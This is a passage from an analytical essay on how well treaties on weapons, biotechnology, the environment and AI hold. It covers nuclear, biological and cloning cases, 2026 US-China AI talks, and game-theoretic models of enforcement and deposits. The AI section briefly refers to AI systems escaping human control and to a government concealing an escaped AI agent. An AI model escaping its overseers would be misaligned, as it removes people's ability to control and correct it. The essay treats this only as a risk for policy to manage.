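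Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once feared. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

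The treaty can't be credited with the whole gap between the forecast and the outcome. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to pick an alarming number. The United States also protected many of the countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. When it discovered South Korea and Taiwan working towards one in the 1970s, it used their dependence on that protection to make them stop. Its role was a bit like that of the gendarmes at Alanya, but it had nuclear weapons itself and did not intend to give them up.

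*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that states with little interest in the bomb are more willing to join. No statistical adjustment can fully capture what a government secretly wanted, but this is decent evidence that the treaty itself had an effect.

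### Limits on the largest arsenals

The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, have also limited each other's arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, although both sides retired many of them without a treaty after the Cold War. The last agreement, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, blaming American hostility and support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The limits ended because the treaty had a fixed term and relations were too poor for the two countries to replace it, not because of any dramatic discovery of cheating.

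Trump wants a new nuclear deal that includes China. According to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. A cap at current levels would make China's inferiority permanent, and an equal cap would require the other two to destroy most of their warheads. Before the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up. He said this would be hard for him to do, but also said a country needs only about ten.

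The meeting produced a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The presidents also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It may still lead to negotiations on limits, because Xi did not repeat China's traditional position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But the last round of nuclear talks between China and the United States, in November 2023, went no further because China objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan, and a similar dispute could easily stop the next round.

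### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. The weapons were unpredictable, the United States already had nuclear ones, and American advisers worried that perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker states. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and nearly every state has joined it. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

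The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, had a veto. Around the time the convention took effect, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

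In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but it took a change of government in Moscow to settle the matter. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson was able to interview victims' families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the facility, and that livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown that way on a single day shortly before people began to fall ill.

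Private information did damage on both sides. Western governments could not see into the Soviet laboratories, and the Soviet Union could not confirm that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. This may partly be self-justification, but inspections would have made it harder for Soviet scientists to believe, or pretend to believe, that they were only keeping up with the Americans.

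Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. The objection had some merit, because vaccine makers and weapon makers can use the same fermenters, and a laboratory can destroy a culture in hours and regrow it from a tiny sample. A uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, is large and has few innocent uses. The convention still has no inspectors, and the United States continues to accuse Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes.

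### Cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many governments soon banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to extend the ban worldwide. Hardly any government defended cloning babies, but the negotiations failed because governments disagreed about research. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, while Britain and several other countries wanted to allow it. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

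There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. The ban on human cloning has held without a global treaty, even though Chinese scientists reported the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018.

The rules on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit, developed similarly. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The only binding international rule is a Council of Europe convention that about thirty countries have ratified. Britain and Germany have not ratified it, but both ban the practice under their own laws.

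In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made the practice a specific crime. China prevented the case from becoming a precedent by acting against someone under its own control, as it did when it closed the illegal foam factories in the Montreal Protocol's CFC-11 case.

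These rules have not faced much pressure. An edited child would take two decades to grow up, so a state that abstained would not soon fall behind its rivals. Current techniques can also cause unintended changes, and parents can avoid passing on most inherited diseases by having their embryos tested and choosing an unaffected one. If editing could reliably produce large gains in health or ability, parents might travel to whichever country allowed it, and a government might start to see its own ban as a disadvantage. In an early sign of commercial interest, two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said in 2025 that they would research the safety of editing embryos.

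### How well treaties work in general

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the broadest statistical attempt to answer this question. The team found 224 studies in the social and health sciences that had measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. They then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis to see whether they showed effects in a consistent direction.

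Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, the sea and security mostly did not. In a comparison of treaties with different designs, enforcement provisions were the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Treaties that worked appeared to do so early, through the social pressure of joining and the spread of norms, rather than through slow changes in domestic law.

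There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Most such studies compare countries that ratified a treaty with countries that did not, and this method does not work for the most successful treaties. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, for example, so there are no outsiders to compare. If a treaty changes how non-members behave, perhaps by making a weapon disreputable everywhere, the comparison will understate its effect. An average across a field can also hide a success. A security treaty that prevented one nuclear war would outweigh many failures, but no statistical study could detect that it had done so.

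The finding about enforcement is also a correlation. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. If so, adding penalties to a different treaty would achieve less than the comparison suggests, or would drive members away. The United States was willing to risk the veto in 1946 partly because it expected to be among the countries imposing penalties.

Even in finance, where treaties do best, experts have found it difficult to tell whether a treaty changes countries' behaviour or attracts countries that would have complied anyway. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept an obligation not to restrict foreign payments for ordinary trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted it were much more likely to keep payments unrestricted. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein argued that most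 of this difference existed before they signed, because the Fund encouraged countries to accept the obligation only once they were ready to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that an effect remained when they compared otherwise similar countries.

### Whether anyone wanted the technology

This selection problem affects the historical cases too. Suppose ten out of a hundred states want a weapon badly enough to build it. The other ninety join a ban, while the ten stay out and build the weapon. The ban looks perfectly effective because no member has the weapon and every non-member does, but it has not stopped anyone. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states usually comply with treaties because most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway. When an agreement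 requires a real sacrifice, the temptation to cheat grows and so does the need for enforcement.

Human cloning fits this account, since few governments saw any use for it and all governments have refrained. The American decision to give up biological weapons fits too, because Nixon thought he was giving up very little. The Soviet Union badly wanted the weapons but joined the ban anyway, because it gave up nothing by joining a treaty without inspections. States that plan to cheat will stay out of a treaty only if they have something to fear from joining.

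Nuclear weapons are the main evidence that this argument has limits. South Korea and Taiwan took real steps towards a bomb, then stopped. Sweden, which could probably have built one, dropped the idea in the 1960s. South Africa gave up weapons it had built. But some of these states stopped because a far stronger one threatened or protected them, and South Africa disarmed after the military threats on its borders had receded and as apartheid was ending. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. This record offers some hope of limiting how many actors hold a powerful technology, but much less of persuading the leading actors to do without it.

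### Advanced AI

Many actors want advanced AI. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Analysts in the report thought China and the United States had a common interest in avoiding AI-assisted terrorism and machines that escape human control, but they expected little substantial cooperation soon because both governments see AI as central to economic and military competition. The same month, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned while announcing the slowdown that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A state in the two-state example has the same worry when it restrains itself without knowing whether its rival will do the same.

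The American and Chinese governments have so far concentrated on communication. In May 2026 they agreed in Beijing to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks were worth having partly for what Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses. In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He described this as a channel for communication and not as anything like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips were not up for discussion, although China had consistently wanted to reopen the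 issue.

At a summit in Washington a few days later, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up the channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements confirming this, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

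The channel's rules left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A government that kept quiet about an escaped AI agent could therefore say that the incident did not qualify. Trump did not seem eager to go much further. He said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and a week after the summit he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). He instead announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies.

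Expectations rose again before the next meeting. Bessent said on 10 November that the United States expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could be useful even between rivals, since neither gains much if the other releases a dangerous model by mistake, but it does not require either side to hold back a model that fails the tests.

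Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Because the guardrails are undefined, the agreement is compatible with almost any policy, including those the two countries already had.

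The understanding on military AI is only slightly more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions, both from the same interview with Bessent on 20 November. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, a human must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. It is also unclear what counts as involvement. The word could describe both an officer who spends a minute questioning each recommendation and one who approves hundreds an hour without reading them. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

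One precedent for limiting military AI is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Promises about conventional forces may be harder to keep, since a side that lets software choose and attack targets without human approval could react faster in battle.

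None of these agreements came with a published way to check compliance or a penalty for violations. Outsiders can see whether the dialogue takes place, but not whether a government has reported every serious incident or whether an officer remained involved in an attack.

Companies that break American chip controls can face heavy fines, and individuals can go to prison, but the United States imposed the controls on its own and China objects to them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department filed a rule closing some loopholes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,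 Brazil and Thailand, with some exemptions for American companies. The rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met.

Bessent saw no contradiction between the controls and the military understanding. He argued that staying ahead was American laboratories' best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that a promise to keep humans involved had nothing to do with competition. His argument is reasonable for a promise that requires neither side to give anything up, but less convincing for limits on AI development itself. China would have little reason to accept a cap that preserved an American lead, just as it resists a cap on warheads, and the Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. The United States is reluctant to give up a lead that it regards as protection.

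The controls could also make an eventual agreement easier, because they keep down the number of companies to monitor and Washington could offer to relax them in return for limits. But they also encourage China to build its own supply of chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the most advanced chips that American law still let them buy, because they were trying to develop alternatives, though he thought they were many years behind. If they succeed, an offer of American chips will be worth less to China.

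Negotiators may reasonably start with something easier. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chips, and that early results could build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that states can start modestly and reach real inspections, since the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the treaty gave it most of its work. Nuclear technology was fairly stable during those years, whereas AI may change a great deal before the two governments have defined what counts as an incident.

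| Case | What governments agreed | Did it hold? | Checking and penalties | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing | No agreement to keep | Proposed international ownership, inspection and punishment without a veto | Neither side would disarm or open up first, and Stalin probably wanted a bomb regardless |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Most states forgo the bomb in return for civilian help and a promise of disarmament | Largely, with nine nuclear states today | IAEA inspections, but penalties depend on powerful states | Enforcement, as in North Korea |
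| New START, 2011 | Equal caps on deployed American and Russian strategic warheads | Until it broke down from 2023 and expired in 2026 | Inspections and data exchanges, with no outside enforcer | Duration and worsening relations |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | No biological weapons | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale | No inspectors, and complaints go to a body with vetoes | Private information |
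| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Similar national bans, but no global treaty | Almost entirely, with He Jiankui the known exception | National courts and police | Differing preferences about embryo research blocked a cloning treaty |
| US–China talks on AI, 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel, undefined guardrails and human involvement in military decisions | Too early to tell | None published | Both want the advantage, and the terms are vague |

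## Enforcement without a government to impose it

If a state breaks a treaty, no court can force it to comply. The injured party can go to the International Court of Justice, but the court cannot carry out a punishment. Agreements between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to join and comply, given how the others will respond. The usual response to cheating is to stop cooperating, which can be enough to deter it if the parties expect to deal with one another for a long time.

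### How repeated dealing can replace a sovereign

Suppose states A and B from the earlier table face the same choice every year. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both cheat, while a state that cheats when its rival shows restraint gets 5. Each state announces that it will show restraint until the other cheats, and will then cheat forever.

Let δ be the weight that A gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Cheating gains A 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and costs it 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Those later losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays when this is at least 2, or when

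δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Most governments should easily meet this threshold if they expect the relationship to last. But δ depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A government that discounts the future by about 5% a year has a δ of 0.95. If it also sees a 10% chance each year that the relationship will collapse for an unrelated reason, its δ falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

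Cheating is more tempting if the other side takes time to notice. If A can cheat for *k* years before B responds, it gains 2 in each of those years and loses 2 in every year after them. Restraint then pays only when δ to the power *k* is at least 0.5, which means

δ ≥ 0.5^(1/*k*)

| Years before the other side responds | Weight needed on the next year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
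| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The government with a weight of 0.86 would keep an agreement if its rival could respond within four years, but break it if the response took five. Faster detection can therefore make up for impatience or doubts about how long the relationship will last. The illegal CFC-11 emissions went on for more than five years before scientists published a warning.

Imperfect detection can be enough to deter cheating. If B catches each year's cheating with probability *q* and retaliates at once, restraint is at least as good as cheating when δ(1 + *q*) is at least 1. With δ = 0.9, B needs to catch only one violation in nine. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) applies similar reasoning to climate agreements and finds that better monitoring also lets countries agree to deeper cuts, because they will comply even when they could gain more by cheating.

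The threat to retaliate forever is the weak point in this scheme. After a violation both states get 1 a year, although they could get 3 by resuming cooperation. Each knows that the other would be tempted to forgive, so neither has much reason to fear permanent retaliation. A more believable punishment would require the cheat to show restraint for a year while its victim cheats. The victim gets 5 that year, so it has an incentive to carry out the punishment, and the cheat accepts 0 because cooperation resumes afterwards. Cheating then gains 2 this year and loses 3 the next, so the required weight rises from one-half to two-thirds.

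### When cheating wins a lasting lead

All of this assumes that the others can still retaliate once they notice. Suppose instead that secret cheating gives A a lead that B can never reverse, so that A gets 5 a year until B notices and *L* a year from then on. If *L* is 3 or more, A does better by cheating, however patient it is, because even after B notices it gets at least as much as it would have by keeping the agreement. A patient state is more tempted to cheat, because it places a higher value on a permanent lead.

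A might cheat even if it weren't certain of gaining the lead. Suppose success would bring A 10 a year forever, while failure would bring the usual 1. Even a state that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat if its chance of success exceeded two-ninths, or about 22%. B can make the same calculation and might cheat first out of fear.

The other parties then have to detect a violation early enough to respond before the violator's lead becomes irreversible. If that takes three years of secret work, they can save the agreement by discovering the work after two years and acting quickly, but not by discovering it after four.

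Assadi describes several technologies that might have this property. An AI system that could do its own engineering might improve itself faster and faster, and the country that had it might outgrow all the others before they could build one. A more moderate acceleration could also be enough. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump might take a country from 15% to 95%. A reliable defence against nuclear missiles could be decisive without any change in wealth, because the country that had it could threaten nuclear attack without fearing retaliation.

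Not every large lead is decisive. Several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time. Britain's advantage took generations to build, which gave its rivals time to copy its machines. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after the Second World War, but the Soviet Union still built a bomb. Poor countries can also deter rich ones. Assadi points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would.

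An agreement is therefore safest when each party keeps some means of retaliation that the restricted technology cannot disable. Under New START, hiding a few hundred warheads would not have let Russia or the United States disarm the other, so either could have waited for evidence of cheating before responding. Editing digital minds to work harder is less clear-cut. Rivals could copy the edits once they noticed them, unless the improved minds had already sped up research so much that nobody could catch up.

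### Why states may not join

A penalty for breaking an agreement does not deter a state that never joined it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modelled the decision to join. He gave a worked example in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

In the FAO example, ten identical countries suffer from the same pollution. Each gains 10 for every unit any country removes, and pays *q*²/8 to remove *q* units. A country that considers only its own interest removes 40 units, because beyond that point another unit would cost it more than 10. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another. With three members, each removes 120 units, and if all ten countries join, each removes 400.

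| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 94,000 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 26,200 | 161,200 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the agreement has two members, a third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but already gets 6,200 outside, so the agreement stops at three. If a fourth country joined and then left, it would remove 120 fewer units, and the other three together would also remove 120 fewer. It would lose 2,400 in benefits from those 240 units but save 3,000 on its own clean-up. The three-member agreement achieves only about 12% of the improvement that full cooperation would bring.

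Real agreements often have many more members, and the number three depends on the formulas for costs and benefits. Barrett later found, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), that the largest group able to sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200, depending on the problem. But large groups tend to form where they achieve little. In another version of the model, which the FAO report also describes, countries deal with each other repeatedly and use only punishments they would be willing to carry out. Lowering the cost of removing pollution raises the largest group that can sustain full cooperation from 67 countries to 102. It also cuts the gain from cooperating by more than half, because countries remove more pollution on their own when doing so is cheaper.

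Countries that look further ahead might do better. Suppose the agreement has five members and nobody who leaves can return. A country that left would get 8,600 instead of 7,000 if the other four stayed together. But a group of four would be unstable, so another member would leave, and the first country would end up with 6,200. It therefore does better to stay. Harstad explains that this reasoning makes groups of five, eight, 13 and 20 stable in models of this kind. In the ten-country example, a group of eight would achieve about three-quarters of the possible improvement. This depends on every member believing that its departure would set off others. That is a demanding assumption, because governments could instead wait for the rest to carry on.

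A country that joins an agreement may still not comply. If a country stays out, the members can reduce their own efforts from the start, but a country that joins and then cheats benefits from their full efforts until they notice. Harstad therefore thinks compliance may be a harder problem than getting countries to join. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 its emissions were 25% above the 1990 level, excluding changes in forests and land use, and in 2011 Canada withdrew.

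Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to secure participation, compliance and deep cuts all at once. Governments can easily get one by giving up another. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan said they would ratify only if they received generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. The other governments agreed, which kept the two countries in the treaty but weakened its effect.

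### Whether states need the threat of punishment

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that scholars exaggerate the need for penalties. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments have limited time, so officials usually follow an established rule instead of reconsidering whether it still benefits their state. Long negotiations let states shape a treaty to suit their interests, and sometimes change what they think those interests are. Officials also feel obliged to obey the law. If violations are widespread, the treaty probably failed to reflect what the parties wanted. Economic and military sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective, so Chayes and Chayes would put more effort into clearer rules, help for states that lack the means to comply, and openness about what each party is doing.

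They admit that counting violations cannot prove their starting assumption. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score this. One of their examples also relies on punishment more than their general argument suggests. They expected that the United States would have reacted with hostility across the whole relationship if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system in breach of the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. This sounds much like the retaliation in the repeated game, even if outrage would have driven it as much as calculation.

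Downs and colleagues think states comply with treaties mainly because most treaties require little of them. They compare using high compliance as evidence to judging school orchestras by how few mistakes they make, since an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can still make few mistakes by choosing easier music. One of their examples is SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that left room for their nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. They also cite Barrett's judgement that the Montreal Protocol may have added little to what countries would have done anyway. That early assessment fits the rich countries better than the poorer ones that later phased out CFCs with help from the fund.

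Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and calculate how much punishment would be needed to sustain tariff cuts of different sizes. A 5% cut holds if each country would respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and with a discount rate of 5%, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

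The history of trade rules supports the same conclusion. Under the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country accused of a violation could block the ruling against it, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also removed that veto and made retaliation much easier.

The history of oil tanker rules partly supports both sides of the debate. From 1954 until 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships routinely exceeded the limit. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that tankers would no longer fill their oil tanks with seawater and pump it out again. Inspectors in port could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Ports could also turn away or detain ships without the right certificate, and a day's detention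 cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Openness mattered a great deal, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but it worked alongside a penalty that ports could impose immediately.

Downs and colleagues concede that some demanding agreements have survived without much enforcement, and that new technologies or ideas can reduce the temptation to cheat. The deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War are an example, but the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. For routine treaties, Chayes and Chayes may well be right that clearer rules and practical help do more good than threats. But preventing an evolutionary future would require states to give up practices that make them stronger, and the case for enforcement is better there.

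### Trade penalties

Members of an agreement can penalize countries that stay out. In the ten-country example, a country that left a group of ten would get 32,600 instead of 20,000, so a penalty of more than 12,600 would persuade it to stay. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked on this principle. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist Nordhaus proposed a broader version in which members adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, the only coalitions that were stable without penalties cut emissions very little. With small tariffs, a large coalition could hold together and make substantial cuts. Inside Story reports a case in which members charge about $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide and put a 4% tariff on imports from non-members.

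A small tariff could be enough to make joining worthwhile. Suppose a country exports $100 billion a year to the club and emits 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A 4% tariff would cost it at most about $4 billion a year, if its exporters absorbed the whole amount. If a $25 carbon price led it to cut 60 million tonnes, the cuts would range in cost from almost nothing to $25 a tonne. At an average of about $12.50, they would cost $750 million, so the country would be better off joining. But if a $100 price led it to cut 160 million tonnes at an average of about $50, the total would be $8 billion, and it would rather pay the tariff. Deeper agreements therefore need larger penalties here too. This calculation is too simple for countries that export oil or gas, because a carbon price would also reduce their sales.

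Threats of tariffs are more believable because tariffs can benefit the country imposing them, by raising revenue or protecting its industries. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared authorised tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that was crucial in the 2000 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to begin. Barrett uses the case to show that a good threat may never have to be carried out. But American steelmakers had by then enjoyed nearly two years of protection, and Barrett suggests that this delay was probably why breaking the rules had been attractive.

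The European Union's carbon border charge is the closest existing policy to a climate club, but its aim is narrower. It is meant to stop production from moving to countries with weaker rules. Since January 2026 importers have owed a charge for the emissions from making steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser and a few other goods, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The charge does not apply to goods such as clothes and furniture, so a country that does nothing about its emissions faces a much smaller penalty than it would under Nordhaus's plan.

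Even so, the charge seems to have influenced some governments. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market. It had a clear reason to, because money its exporters pay at home stays in Turkey. Other countries resisted. Russia challenged the charge at the WTO, India called it unfair, and in a trade deal with the United States in August 2025, the European Commission promised to look for more flexibility in applying it. A tariff on everything would probably provoke a stronger reaction, and Barrett doubts that severe trade restrictions would be credible or widely accepted as legitimate.

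### Why states decline to punish

Punishing violators is itself a collective action problem. If ten states would all benefit from deterring a cheat, but each loses trade by imposing sanctions, each would rather leave the sanctions to the others. The violator may also be an ally whose help these states will need on something else. The Kyoto Protocol had a committee, the Enforcement Branch, that could impose penalties. But *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* points out that the penalties were not legally binding, and that countries faced no further penalty for failing to carry them out.

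Leaders may also want to keep the option of cheating. Downs and colleagues argue that politicians expect occasional pressure from domestic industries to violate agreements, so they choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that cheating is still worthwhile when the pressure is severe.

In 1997 European governments agreed that a euro country with an excessive budget deficit could be required to make an interest-free deposit, which would become a fine if the deficit continued. France and Germany both exceeded the deficit limit a few years later, and in November 2003 the finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. In 2016 governments found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, but set their fines at zero. The ministers who decided these cases knew that their own countries might need leniency one day.

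### Deposits

*A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*, a 2012 paper by Jon Hovi and colleagues, proposes that governments pay a deposit before anyone has broken the rules. Each country would deposit a large sum when it ratified a climate agreement and add to it every year until the period covered by its emissions target began. At the end of that period, countries that had met their targets would get everything back with interest, and the others would lose some or all of their money.

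In the two-state example, a deposit larger than 2 is enough to deter cheating if the loss is certain and prompt. A state that cheats a restrained rival gets 5 but loses the deposit, which leaves it with less than the 3 it would get from restraint. If the chance of losing the deposit is only one-half, the deposit has to exceed 4. If cheating goes unnoticed for five years, the cheater gains 10 in total, so the deposit has to exceed 10 unless the parties can also retaliate in other ways. Countries confident of complying lose little by paying the deposit, because they expect to get it back with interest.

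Deposits make punishment easier because the holder only has to keep money it already has. Nobody has to start a trade war or collect a fine from an unwilling government. But the parties have to trust the holder. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. This showed that governments can block even a nuclear power's money if they hold it, and that they may do so over a dispute unrelated to the terms of the deposit. China, for instance, might reasonably refuse to leave a large deposit in New York or Brussels. Splitting the money among several countries would reduce the risk of seizure, but countries friendly to a violator might then give back the share they hold.

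The violator can also pressure the holders. Belgium, where most of the frozen Russian money was, resisted proposals in 2025 to use it for a loan to Ukraine, partly because it feared Russian lawsuits and retaliation.

Someone also has to decide whether a violation has occurred. If the parties vote, they may protect their allies, as the euro countries' finance ministers protected one another. If compliant countries share the forfeited money, they have a reason to find violations that did not happen. An independent panel avoids some of these problems, and governments can agree that its rulings take effect unless every government votes to reject them, as they agreed for trade disputes in the 1990s. But powerful states can disable such a body. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that lost a case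 could then block the ruling by appealing.

A deposit would do little to deter a state that expected to gain a decisive lead by cheating, since the lead could be worth more than any deposit and the state might be able to take its money back by force. Deposits would be more useful for agreements where cheating brings a limited gain, which include most pollution treaties and perhaps some limits on weapons.

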